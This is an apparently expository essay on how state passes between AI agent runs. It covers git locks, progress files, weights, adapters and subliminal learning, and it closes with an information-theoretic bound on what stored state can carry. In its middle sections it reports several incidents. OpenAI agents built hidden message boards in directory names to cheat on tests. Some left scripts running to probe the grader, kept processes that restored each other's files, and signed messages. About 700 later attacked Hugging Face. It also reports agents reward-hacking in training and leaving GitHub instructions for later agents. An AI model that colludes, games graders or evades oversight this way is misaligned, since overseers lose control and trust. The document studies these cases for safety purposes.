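Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a project that ran almost entirely on traces of this kind. Sixteen agents spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Over nearly 2,000 sessions they produced 100,000 lines of code that can compile the Linux kernel. Each session began in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files, and had nothing from earlier sessions in its context. (A script running in a loop started the sessions, so they had no parent and were not strictly sub-agents, but state could last in the same kinds of places.)

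The agents shared one repository in git, a program that keeps a history of every saved change, or commit, to a project's files. Each agent copied the repository into its container, worked on the copy and pushed its changes back. Carlini provided no other means of communication and no agent to direct the others.

To avoid doing the same work twice, an agent first claimed a task by writing a small text file, called a lock. One of Carlini's examples is parse_if_statement.txt, which would claim the code that reads "if" statements. Such a file goes through these steps:

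1. An agent writes the file to a folder called current_tasks and shares it through the repository.
2. A second agent tries to claim the same task. Git doesn't accept both claims, so the second agent has to pick another task.
3. The first agent writes the code, merges in the other agents' changes, pushes the result and removes the lock.
4. The loop starts a new session in a fresh container. The new agent copies the repository and finds the finished code and no lock.

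A lock file records only that an agent has taken a task, but this changes what a second agent does. Deleting the lock removes it from the current files but not from the version history, where, as Carlini points out, readers can still see the agents taking locks. If an agent crashed before removing its lock, later agents might avoid a task that nobody was working on.

Other traces lasted longer.

| What a session left | What kept it | How it could reach a later session |
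|---|---|---|
| Code | The current version of the repository | The agent read the code or built on it |
| Tests | The current version of the repository | A test failed and printed an error |
| Commits | Git's history, even for files since deleted | The agent searched the history |
| READMEs and progress files | The repository, until an agent rewrote them | The agent read them to get its bearings |
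| Notes on failed approaches and remaining tasks | The repository, if the agent had pushed them | An agent that took up the same bug opened them |

Tests carried state partly through a person, Carlini, who watched for mistakes the agents were making and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end of the project, when new features kept breaking old ones, Carlini also set up automatic checks to block such changes. An agent that ran into one of these checks was affected by earlier agents' mistakes, though it had probably never read about them.

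Code can also persist without being much use to the next agent. Carlini found that the agents often reimplemented functions the project already had, and assigned one agent to merge the duplicates.

Agents also did the same thing without learning it from each other. When they began compiling the Linux kernel, all of them hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote one another's changes. They all made these fixes because they shared the same code, task and model.

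The loop gave every session the same prompt file, with instructions for Claude to keep going until the work was perfect. The project's overall goal lasted for two weeks because a script kept supplying it. Smaller goals could come from the repository, for example from a failing test or a list of remaining tasks. In another harness, which Anthropic describes, one agent broke a product specification into a task list, and a coding agent worked through it one feature at a time. The later sessions' goals therefore came from an artifact that another agent had written.

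### Progress files

Code records what an agent chose but usually not what it tried and rejected. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a project in which Claude spent several days writing software that predicts properties of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Claude kept a progress file, CHANGELOG.md, which Mishra-Sharma calls the agent's portable long-term memory.

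A sample entry records that the agent tried the numerical method Tsit5, found it unsuitable for the equations and switched to Kvaerno5. Without the entry, an agent in a later session would find Kvaerno5 in the code but no reason not to try Tsit5 again. Mishra-Sharma warns that later sessions repeat failed approaches if nobody records them. The reviewer's suspicion about the sorting code is also information that the code doesn't preserve, because a check that finds nothing wrong leaves the code unchanged.

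As with a memory directory, an agent may not open the file unless someone tells it to, for example with "Read CHANGELOG.md and pick up the next task".

Progress files can also pass mistakes on to later sessions. For a while, the agent in this project tested its code at only one setting of the physical parameters. If it had recorded good accuracy during that time, it could have read the entry in a later session and overestimated the code's reliability.

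In both projects, people set up the shared files and knew where to look for them, whereas agents at OpenAI found their own place to store state.

### Notes in a package repository

In 2026, OpenAI trained and tested many of its agents in separate containers. When an agent needed extra software, its container could get it from a package repository, a server that stores software components for other programs to install. Many agents shared this server, which ran a product called Artifactory. In most of this work, OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate.

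On May 8, an agent stuck on a spreadsheet task left a stray file on the server. On May 12, another agent couldn't reach a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note asking for it: "upload if found!" Other agents began finding notes like this on May 13, according to OpenAI, and over time the notes became a message board.

The May 12 note was a request to other agents, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that improvised channels often began with a note or file that an agent had left as external memory. Another agent then found it and realised that it could use the same place to communicate. A scratchpad file can thus become a shared record without its author intending it.

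The server kept the notes because it normally stored files beyond the life of any one container. In early July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5 and switched to a new one on July 6, which cleared the message board as a side effect. An internal team had seen activity on the board in late May, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know about it. OpenAI preserved the old server's storage, so copies of the notes may still exist, but agents that ran later in July could not access them through the new server.

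OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. By 17:00 UTC on July 8, some agents were requesting web pages with invented names, and the server stored those names where other agents could see them. About five hours later, an agent that didn't know about this channel started what became the main message board. It had concluded that its task was impossible, and its first message asked for ideas.

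The board reappeared after its stored messages were gone. The new agents had a shared server, difficult tasks and, in most cases, the same model, which may have been enough for them to reinvent it. OpenAI thinks training had also encouraged the habit, which would make the weights part of the explanation.

### Messages in directory names

The agents put their messages in files in May and in directory names in July. An agent created a directory with the message as its name, using underscores for spaces, and other agents read the message by listing the directories. Someone who opened the directories to look for notes could have found them empty.

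Almost all these names began with "zz". The agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top, where a newcomer would see them first. METR suggests that the board's founder may have got the idea from an existing repository whose name happened to start that way.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They used the board mainly to look for ways to cheat on their tests, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

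A directory name can hold only a little text, so agents split longer files into hundreds or thousands of names. METR identified 5,855 files in OpenAI's July 20 copy of the board. It could decode 4,489, and the other 1,366 (23%) were incomplete or corrupted. A later agent that found one of those would have had to work with fragments or ask for the file again.

METR also tested how well it could trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors. It found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and a probable author in six more, so the write path is unusually well documented. Particular anecdotes are less certain because METR left most of the reading to AI agents, whose mistakes the investigators sometimes noticed only later.

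The board's mailboxes show how agents can both reinvent an idea and copy it. On July 9 an agent created a directory as its personal mailbox, but no other agent ever posted there. About five hours later, a second agent had trouble with the length of the main listing and made its own inbox. METR believes that the second agent had the idea independently. The two agents had the same problem, and a directory inside a directory is a fairly obvious solution.

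Eight hours after that, another agent created an inbox. Within about seven minutes, a peer had looked at it, reasoned that it would adopt the new convention, and set up its own inbox, which eventually held 124 entries. In this case, the second inbox would probably not have appeared when it did without the first. The agents' recorded reasoning shows which of them had copied, which could not be determined from the directories alone. By July 13, METR counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes.

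### Notes that outlast their author's context

Sometimes a container reset to an earlier state. According to METR, a reset also returned the agent's context to an earlier point but did not affect the messages it had already posted. Agents seem to have responded by occasionally backing up their notes to the board.

In METR's sample of 100 messages from the board, two came from work that a reset had wiped from their author's transcript. The same agent wrote both, and in its later reasoning it mentioned seeing messages that it had sent but did not remember. The board thus kept information about the agent's work that its transcript lacked. METR estimates that resets removed 3 to 4% of these agents' activity after they found the board, so an investigator who relied on transcripts alone would have missed some of it.

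To detect container resets, one agent built a background process that posted a message at regular intervals. When the messages stopped, the other agents could tell roughly when the container had reset. A search for stored notes would not have found this evidence, because it was a gap in the record.

### Processes that outlive a run

A process, or running program, that an agent starts may keep running after the agent stops. In ordinary coding, a sub-agent might start a test server on Monday and fail to close it. If the machine stays on, Thursday's sub-agent may be unable to start its own server because the old one is still using the same network port.

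Some of OpenAI's agents left scripts running to learn how the automatic grading program worked. The program ran only after they had submitted their answers, and submitting normally ended their runs. The scripts waited for a program to read a certain file, then posted a message to the board. One agent reasoned that it would never see the result and called setting up the script altruistic.

The agent wrote a script, and the container kept it running after the submission. The script's message stayed on the package server, where other agents read it. By then no model was running for the original agent, so the script could carry out the instructions written in it but could not form a new plan.

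Several early scripts went off because their own agents had touched the file, and those agents apologised on the board, but a few later scripts reported on the real grader. METR found 351 entries that looked like messages from such scripts but expects most were false alarms, because the wording doesn't show whether the agent had already stopped.

A message that appears after the end of a transcript is weak evidence that a process outlived its agent. One message in METR's sample appeared about three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended. A background process had sent it, so the container was still running. METR thinks it more likely that the agent was still running too and that the end of the transcript is missing, though the process may have outlived the agent.

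The scripts also show how a line of work can outlast the agents that start it. Agents that had nearly used up their budgets ran the first experiments on July 9, and the idea then largely lapsed. Later, an agent coordinating much of the work read the early reports and assigned other agents to continue. On July 11, one of the new scripts reported part of the command that starts the grader, and later agents used this information in their own scripts.

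In another case, two agents agreed to protect each other's files. Each ran a process that checked the server for the other's file and uploaded it again if it was missing. As METR understands it, the purpose was to preserve the files if either agent crashed or stopped. An investigator who deleted one of these files to test whether it mattered might have found it restored a few seconds later.

### Successors, names and signing keys

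About ten hours after an agent started the main board, a new agent arrived with the same task. The new agent had much more budget left, so the first agent sent it a file of findings and current projects. The new agent called the first its predecessor and decided not to repeat a check that was listed as done in the file.

The file clearly carried state forward, because without it the newcomer would have had a reason to make the check. But the founder and the newcomer were different agents. They ran at the same time for a while, with separate contexts, and the newcomer chose a name to distinguish itself from the founder. Their names were similar because both agents had taken them from the task.

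The newcomer later sent hundreds of assignments. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work from the newcomer, directly or through other agents. If one of these agents pursued a project for a day, the goal may have come from a message rather than from its original instructions.

Agents could also take over a role from one another. In one team, a shared file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to upload it, since only the responsible agent was supposed to do so. The teammate looked up what an agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and then restored the file. When the responsible agent returned, it thanked the teammate. The role and the rule for filling it had both continued while the responsible agent was absent.

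Anyone could post under any name, and on July 13 an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another. Some agents then began signing their messages. A signing key has a private part, which the owner uses to compute a signature for each message, and a public part, which lets anyone who has it check signatures but not produce them. If two messages have valid signatures from the same key, whoever signed them had access to its private part.

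METR found 19 public keys on the board by the end of July 13 and 429 signed messages. The most active key signed 90 of them, while three keys signed only one message each. These signatures are better evidence of continuity than a name, but they have limits:

- An agent could claim any name when it first posted a key, because no earlier record tied the key to an agent.
- An agent could copy its private key to another agent or to a script, and the signatures would look the same.
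- Readers didn't always check. One agent acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

The first of these limits mattered less for METR, which had transcripts and could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. METR concluded that a name on the board usually referred to one agent.

Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on July 12. Because so many stopped at once, METR thinks an outside process ended them. The board remained, and the first signed messages appeared on it more than a day later. After July 13, another group of agents, which METR did not investigate, discovered the board and also began signing messages.

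OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents running a different model found and reused key material and code that earlier runs had left on the server. This is particularly strong evidence of transfer, because two agents can independently think of the same mailbox or directory name but have practically no chance of generating the same secret key. The earlier runs had ended or were separate, and the later agents had access to the material on the server but not to the earlier transcripts, and they ran on different weights.

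### Posts on a public wiki

Agents also left messages on the open internet, in what the finders believe is a separate case. The finders published their data and analysis on collusion.wiki, which contains about 18,000 posts. Most of the posts came from a German-language wiki that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade.

The agents were answering rounds of timed research questions, and many had the same questions. They first posted useful links on May 24. On June 16 they began messaging one another directly. Over the next seven days they made about 13,000 edits, asking for answers, pooling results and storing parts of a dataset across several pages. Activity fell sharply on June 22, a day after the finders first saw visits from addresses they attribute to OpenAI employees.

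The wiki's history kept every edit longer than 64 characters, so the finders could reconstruct many pages that an administrator had deleted. Short posts, such as bare answers to questions, were the most likely to disappear. Other sites the agents used had different retention rules, and a few deleted pages are lost. One agent noticed that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page with a name beginning with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. The "zz" prefix on OpenAI's package server had a different purpose, so the similarity doesn't suggest that the two groups were in contact.

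It is harder to establish who read the posts than who wrote them. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a request from internet addresses belonging to a tool that OpenAI's models use to fetch web pages. This is good evidence that the text reached other agents, but the people who found the posts couldn't see the agents' reasoning, so they usually can't tell whether a post changed what its reader did. One post probably did, because another agent reported success with the technique it described 14 minutes after it appeared.

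The finders are also unsure whether the agents were in training or taking a test. They attribute the agents to OpenAI because the agents said they were OpenAI's and because 98.5% of about 17,000 edits on the main wiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. This evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face incident don't explicitly mention the wiki.

The names on the wiki could also mislead an investigator. There are more than 3,700 different names, and some contain dates, such as "OAIResearchMar26". The finders think each agent had been told a different, randomly chosen date, so "Mar26" doesn't mean the agent began work in March and was still active in June.

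### What the design documents left out

For two months from early May, the package server was the most important place where agents left notes, but the environment's design documents would have given a reader little reason to expect this. They would have described the server as a source of software. If somebody at OpenAI had used the documents in early May to list the places where state could pass between runs, the list would probably have included the containers, which were separate for each run, and the official tool for communication between agents, which was off in most of this work.

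Experience with the first board would not have been enough to correct the list. Someone who added "text files on the package server" after the July outage would still have missed directory names. OpenAI responded on July 20 by disabling 311 repositories on the server that agents had used for messages.

METR scanned the transcripts afterwards for communication outside the main board and found several other places, but missed one channel. Another scan, for attempts to change or delete messages, showed that agents had also been communicating through "properties", small labels attached to entries on the server. Others had exchanged files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board accounted for at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on the package server, so any missed channels were probably minor, but agents could still use a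 minor channel to pass on a key or a goal.

A list based on the purpose of each part of a system tends to miss such places. It is safer to go through the tools an agent can use and ask what each one can change, including names, labels, the order of entries and whether a process is running, then ask which of those changes a later run could notice. This takes a few minutes for the code reviewer, which has three tools for reading and searching. An agent that can run any command can change far more than anyone is likely to write down, which weakens any argument that depends on the list being complete.

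## Model weights and adapters

Persistent state can also reside in a model's weights, which agents can't change with their tools. An ordinary run doesn't alter the weights, but training does. OpenAI trained some of its agents during the weeks when the first message board existed, and agents running the trained model later built a second board on an empty server. A habit stored in the weights is one possible explanation.

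### Why an ordinary run leaves the weights unchanged

The server only reads the weights when it generates a token. A separate program changes them by comparing the model's output with a target, calculating how each weight contributed to the difference, and adjusting them all slightly. An ordinary service doesn't run that program when it answers a request. One copy of the weights usually serves many customers, so adjusting it for one customer's agent would also change how the other customers' agents behave.

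An engineer could confirm this for Monday's review by computing a checksum of the weights file before and after the run. A checksum is a short number that almost certainly changes if the file does. The two checksums would match no matter how much the reviewer had found out.

### From a transcript to a new model

A run can still change the weights by a longer route:

1. The developer keeps the run's transcript or a score for it.
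2. The developer selects it for training, along with a great many others.
3. The training software adjusts the weights.
4. The developer tests the new model and deploys it.
5. Every later sub-agent that uses the new model runs on the adjusted weights.

Most runs probably never get past the second step. Those that do can affect the weights in two main ways. The developer can train the model to imitate a transcript by making its tokens more probable. Or the developer can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. A basic form of the update is

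$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x;\ \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is what the model wrote, $R$ is its score, $b$ is the average score for comparable attempts and $\eta$ is a small step size. The last factor gives the direction to move each weight to make $y$ more likely. If an attempt scores below average, the weights move in the opposite direction.

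The grader rewards any behavior that scores well, including cheating. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to write files into the environment that held the original, copied the answer and got a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the site had no control for this. The agent found that its browser had full administrator rights and used them to change the time, which also earned a reward.

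Repeated small updates can make a rare action common. Suppose a model probes its environment in 1% of attempts, so the odds are 1 to 99, and each round of training multiplies those odds by 1.1. After 50 rounds the odds are about 117 to 99, and the model probes in 54% of attempts. The final weights needn't contain any record of which early attempts started the increase.

### How long the route takes

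During reinforcement learning, the delay can be short because the next batch of attempts uses the updated weights. One agent's reward can therefore influence other agents later in the same training run.

Moving a model from training to another use takes longer. OpenAI began training several research models in May and June 2026, and by July 8 agents running one of them were taking cybersecurity tests. A timeline that the programmer Simon Willison reconstructed from OpenAI's talk about the incident dates the start of one training run to May 7 (Willison, 2026). If that run produced the tested model, the move took about two months. Willison wonders whether OpenAI meant an evaluation rather than a training run, but the later technical report also places the agents' first notes during training in May. Public release usually involves more testing, so it is reasonable to expect a delay of months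 for a large model, though a developer who collects feedback continuously could release small updates much faster.

The weights are therefore unlikely to explain what the code reviewer knows on Thursday. Even if the developer released a new model on Wednesday, it would probably have chosen the training data before Monday's review.

### Why the result belongs to the model

If Monday's review did enter training, it would affect every later agent that uses the new model, including translators and other companies' reviewers. It would link Thursday's "code-reviewer" to Monday's run no more closely than it linked those other agents. The effect would also be hard to attribute to Monday's run, because thousands of similar reviews may have pushed the weights in the same direction.

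Copies of a model and models derived from it also inherit changes to its weights. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the incident by July 23, but then found another checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from one point in training) still in use and shut it down on July 29. It also stopped training and running models derived from the main one. A new server was enough to clear the message board, but undoing a habit in the weights requires training against it or going back to a checkpoint from before it formed.

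### What training tends to carry

Training carries skills and dispositions more readily than particular episodes, because an update averages over many attempts. If a thousand reviews each find a different rounding error, training on them reinforces the shared practice of checking for rounding more than the file names and dates, which vary from review to review. The model might become better at spotting rounding errors and still be unable to say what a particular review found. It can learn a specific fact if the training text repeats it often enough, and sometimes from fewer mentions, so failing to recall an episode doesn't prove that the episode was missing from the training data.

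The agents on OpenAI's second message board behaved as this would predict. Many of them reacted to the board with complete surprise. METR quotes one that reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI had trained this model while an earlier board existed, yet the agents didn't seem to recall it. That training might still have made them more likely to look for other agents.

METR gives another possible example of a learned disposition. The agents worked hard to fake the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training on a model's written reasoning, and METR suggests that the agents may have learned from this not to worry about graders reading it. They could also have learned this from the published paper about the test.

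How often a disposition in the weights shows in a model's behavior still depends on the context. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the cybersecurity test. Using the system prompt and harness from its public ChatGPT service could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. A later run on the same weights may therefore show no sign of a behavior that was common in an earlier run.

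A run can also affect the weights of later models by leading developers to train against its behaviour. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and it is expanding the use of graders that reward stopping when a task is impossible. If this training works, the July agents will have made later models less likely to behave as they did.

### Adapters

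A developer doesn't have to change all of a model's weights. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained to work alongside the original ones, which stay fixed. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the most common method, the adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ by adding the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as $W$.

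Because an adapter is a separate file, it can be applied to only some of the agents that share a base model. A company could train an adapter on its reviewers' transcripts and load it only for sub-agents called "code-reviewer". Earlier reviews would then affect every later run in that role, but not translators running on the same base model.

An adapter also makes it easier to check whether a behavior depends on a change to the weights. Removing $BA$ restores the original $W$ exactly, so an engineer can run the same task with and without the adapter. If the reviewer's new habit disappears when the adapter is removed, the habit depended on the adapter. Tracing the habit to Monday's review in particular would require examining the training data.

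### Learning during use

Some designs adjust parameters while the model reads. After each token or block of text, the software computes an error $\ell$ and takes a small step to reduce it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_t;\ \theta_t)$$

The argument about the key-value cache assumed fixed weights, but here the weights change. The changed parameters are derived state only while the starting weights, the update rule and the text in its original order all survive, because software needs all three to repeat the updates.

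If the server discards $\theta_t$ at the end of a run and starts the next one from the original weights, the learning is lost. If it saves the parameters and loads them on Thursday, Monday's run could influence the new reviewer without leaving a note or any text in the reviewer's context. The memory features of Claude Code and Codex described so far all store text or files, so they don't need this kind of learning. For a service that does update its model from live use, an investigator would need to know when the model was last updated, whether the change went into shared weights or an adapter, and which runs load it.

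### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A new model can acquire a trait even if its developer removes every transcript that mentions the trait from the training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic design. A teacher model gets an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers. The researchers train a student model on those numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat, and it may answer in the teacher's style, with "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service, and also found it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model.

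Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, looked for a stronger version of the effect. Instead of instructing the teacher, they added a vector to its activations. They first trained the vector $v$ to make a chosen answer, such as "owl", more likely. Then they added it at every token $j$ in a set of layers while the teacher wrote numbers:

$$h_j^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_j^{(\ell)} + \alpha v$$

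The strength $\alpha$ was set to the highest value at which the teacher still did the task properly. Replies containing anything other than numbers were discarded. The student was then trained on 10,000 examples for four passes.

The experiment covered four small open-weight models, nine animals and eight longer statements, such as "AI is superior to humans", with four repetitions of each. For comparison, the researchers also trained students on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The preference for an animal passed meaningfully to the student in all four models with the added vector, but only in Qwen with an instructed teacher.

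Instructed teachers failed to pass on the longer statements. The vector made these statements clearly more probable in all four models, but still so unlikely that students rarely produced them. A general preference for owls is easier to transfer this way than a claim about who runs a particular company, and a detailed episode would presumably be harder still.

Teacher and student in these experiments start as the same model, which probably helps the bias transfer. In one explanation, which Morgulis and Hewitt attribute to Schrodi and colleagues, the task largely determines what the teacher writes at most points in a number sequence, but at some points several continuations are about equally likely and the teacher's bias decides between them. The effects of these choices add up over thousands of examples. A model with unrelated weights would have such near-ties at different points, so training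 it on the same numbers should transfer less of the preference for owls.

Morgulis and Hewitt also found that training shifted the student's activations in the direction of the teacher's vector, mostly at the layers where they had added it. When they instead subtracted the vector from the teacher's activations, the student's generally shifted the opposite way. They then trained a new vector on the numbers alone, and it closely resembled the original. A developer with access to the model's internals could try to train a vector in the same way on data they suspect contains a hidden leaning.

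Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the effect grows and then shrinks as the adapter's rank increases, and disappears when training changes all the weights. According to Morgulis and Hewitt, Feng found it at every rank after tuning the other settings. Their own method worked when training changed all the weights, but it sends a stronger signal than an instruction does, so subliminal learning from an instruction could still fail under the same training. Results from the GPT models don't help settle this, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service changes the weights.

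For sub-agents, this means a disposition could pass from one model's runs into another model through code or data that looks harmless. METR raises the possibility that OpenAI's research model may have influenced public models by generating training data, but did not investigate it. OpenAI says it will test the alignment of internal models it uses to teach other models. There is still a large gap between the experiments and this worry. The students trained on thousands of examples from a single biased teacher, whereas ordinary training data mixes many sources, and Morgulis and Hewitt did not test anything as complicated as a habit of building message boards.

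### Why the message board came back

Within three days of OpenAI's switch to an empty package server, agents were exchanging messages again. If these agents were in training, their weights could have kept changing. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training after the outage. But OpenAI's reports and METR's account describe the July work as evaluations, in which the weights stay fixed. Anything in the weights that helped the agents rebuild the board must therefore have been there when they started.

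One explanation is that agents learned the habit in training. If using the first board improved their scores, reinforcement learning would have made such behaviour more common. OpenAI found that agents in training did learn to use improvised channels in rare cases and that training reinforced this. During one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The rise suggests that agents learned the behaviour, but if this run overlapped with the first board, agents late in the run also found a fuller board with more to share, so the rate could have risen even if their weights had stayed the same.

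OpenAI believes the behaviour began as generalisation from multi-agent training. The company trains models to delegate work to sub-agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. A model that has learned that other agents are useful might look for them even without the tool. The behaviour could still be a learned habit, because generalisation could have produced the first messages and rewards could then have made them more frequent.

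The agents may also have rediscovered the idea. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that used more reasoning were also more likely to join the board, as one would expect if they found it by searching longer.

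METR's account of the main board's founder also describes what looks like rediscovery. The agent didn't know about the earlier channel. While exploring the server for code or leaked information, it found that it could create directories, and it made several to see whether that would help it cheat. It thought of putting a message in a directory name only seven hours later, after it had concluded that its task was impossible and noticed that other agents were using the server. Still, the founder's transcript can't rule out a trained habit of looking for peers, which could have produced the same reasoning.

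The first board is better evidence that agents can do this without an earlier board to learn from. The agent that left the note on May 12 thought of asking others for its missing file and added, "but likely no". But it may already have had multi-agent training, so its note doesn't count against OpenAI's explanation.

A case in the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) suggests that the behaviour doesn't depend on OpenAI's server. During a cybersecurity test, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The institute doesn't say which model left the messages, but 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions it counted came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to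 believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so apparently impossible tasks can't fully explain the rule-breaking.

Researchers could separate the explanations by running different checkpoints in identical environments, with the same tasks, budgets and prompts and a package server that contains no messages. The table shows how often each explanation, taken alone, predicts that agents would start a board.

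| Model being tested | Habit learned from the first board | Generalisation from multi-agent training | Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from before the first board | Rarely | Often, if multi-agent training had begun | Often |
| Checkpoint from just before the wipe | Often | Often | Often |
| Similar model with no board in its training | Rarely | Often | Often |
| Similar model with a board but no multi-agent tasks | Often | Rarely | Often |

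The most informative first step would be to compare the first two checkpoints. If both built boards equally often, the weeks with the first board would have added little. If only the later one built them, training would be the likely cause, though the researchers would still have to check whether that checkpoint had simply become better at navigating a server. The similar model trained without a board would help them check this, since it should have gained the same skill. They could also replace the impossible tasks with solvable ones, which should make boards rare for every checkpoint if rediscovery is the main explanation.

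The researchers would need many separate groups of agents, each with its own server. Once one agent posts a message, others in its group can read it and copy the idea, so a thousand agents on one server provide only one independent observation of how a board begins. The best measure would be whether and when an agent in each group first posts a message to other agents.

I would expect the comparison to show some of both.

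## From a list of places to limits on what can persist

Monday's review can affect Thursday's only through some place that keeps a trace of it, and every such place has limits. Some claims about what Thursday's reviewer remembers would need more than those limits allow, so an investigator can reject them even if the two reports look strikingly alike. The argument has four premises:

1. A run's behaviour depends only on the model's weights, its input tokens, the results of its tool calls, any cache that the server loads for it, and chance in the choice of tokens.
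2. An earlier run can affect a later one only by changing at least one of these.
3. The investigator's list includes every place through which the earlier run could have made such a change.
4. Each place on the list has a capacity, a lifetime and a limited set of readers.

A claim about persistent state is therefore false if it requires the listed places to hold more information than they can, to keep it longer than they last, or to be read by something that has no access to them.

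Knowing how long stored state lasts and who can read it is often enough to judge a claim about persistence, without any arithmetic. Suppose Monday's reviewer had no memory directory, nobody recorded or acted on its report, and the programmer opens a new session on Thursday. The old transcript still contains the suspicion about the sorting code, but the harness loads it only when resuming that reviewer. Unless the new reviewer opened the transcript file itself, it can't have got the suspicion from Monday's run.

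### The data-processing inequality

Comparing capacities requires a measure of information. The usual unit is the bit, the amount a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the content $S$ of a place takes each possible value $s$ with probability $p(s)$, its entropy is

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

The entropy of a place's contents is the average number of bits that someone learns by reading the place. With $N$ possible contents, the entropy is at most $\log_2 N$, and it equals this maximum when all $N$ are equally likely.

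Let $A$ be the earlier run, including everything that could have gone differently in it, and let $Y$ be the later run's behaviour. Their mutual information is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Here $H(Y \mid A)$ is the average entropy left in $Y$ once $A$ is known. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero when $A$ and $Y$ are independent.

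A common cause can create mutual information even if nothing passes between the runs. In the earlier example of two reviewers who keep no notes, Monday's and Thursday's reports have about 0.34 bits of mutual information across all projects. Among projects that contain the rounding bug, the reports have no mutual information because each reviewer catches or misses the bug independently. They also have none among projects without the bug, because neither reviewer reports anything.

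The argument therefore uses conditional mutual information, $I(A;Y \mid C)$, which is the average information $A$ gives about $Y$ when $C$ is held fixed. $C$ stands for the shared causes that the counterfactual test also held fixed, such as the weights and the instructions. Thursday's random choices also have to be unrelated to Monday's. If both runs started from the same random seed, that seed belongs in $C$.

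Now let $S$ be all the stored state that the earlier run could have changed and the later run can reach. If every route from $A$ to $Y$ passes through $S$, then the earlier run gives no further information about the later one to someone who already knows $S$ and $C$. In symbols, $I(A;Y \mid S,C) = 0$. The information that $A$ gives about $S$ and $Y$ together is the same whichever of them one looks at first, so

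$$I(A;Y \mid C) + I(A;S \mid Y,C) = I(A;S \mid C) + I(A;Y \mid S,C)$$

The last term is zero and the others can't be negative, which leaves

$$I(A;Y \mid C) \le I(A;S \mid C) \le H(S \mid C) \le H(S)$$

The step from $Y$ to $S$ follows from the data-processing inequality. Copying a note, summarising it or reasoning about it can't increase the information it contains about Monday's run. The remaining steps hold because a place can't contain more information about a run than it contains in total, and because knowing the shared causes doesn't raise the average uncertainty about its content.

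*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the same inequality to messages between agents. The messages come from the full context, so they can't contain more information about the correct answer than the context does, and an ideal reasoner would do at least as well with the context as with the messages. Actual models sometimes do worse with the full context, as one did in the travel task described earlier.

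The capacities of several places add up if the earlier run can use them all at once, but if the content has to go through them in turn, the smallest sets the limit. For example, if a parent reads a 500-token report and then writes a 60-token task message, the new reviewer can learn at most 60 tokens' worth about Monday from that message.

### A report, a notes file and a transcript

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token can hold at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of ways for agents to communicate without text, gives about 15 to 17 bits per token. A 500-token report can hold at most $500 \times 16.6 \approx 8{,}300$ bits. A file holds 8 bits per byte. The table applies these figures to three things that Claude Code might keep.

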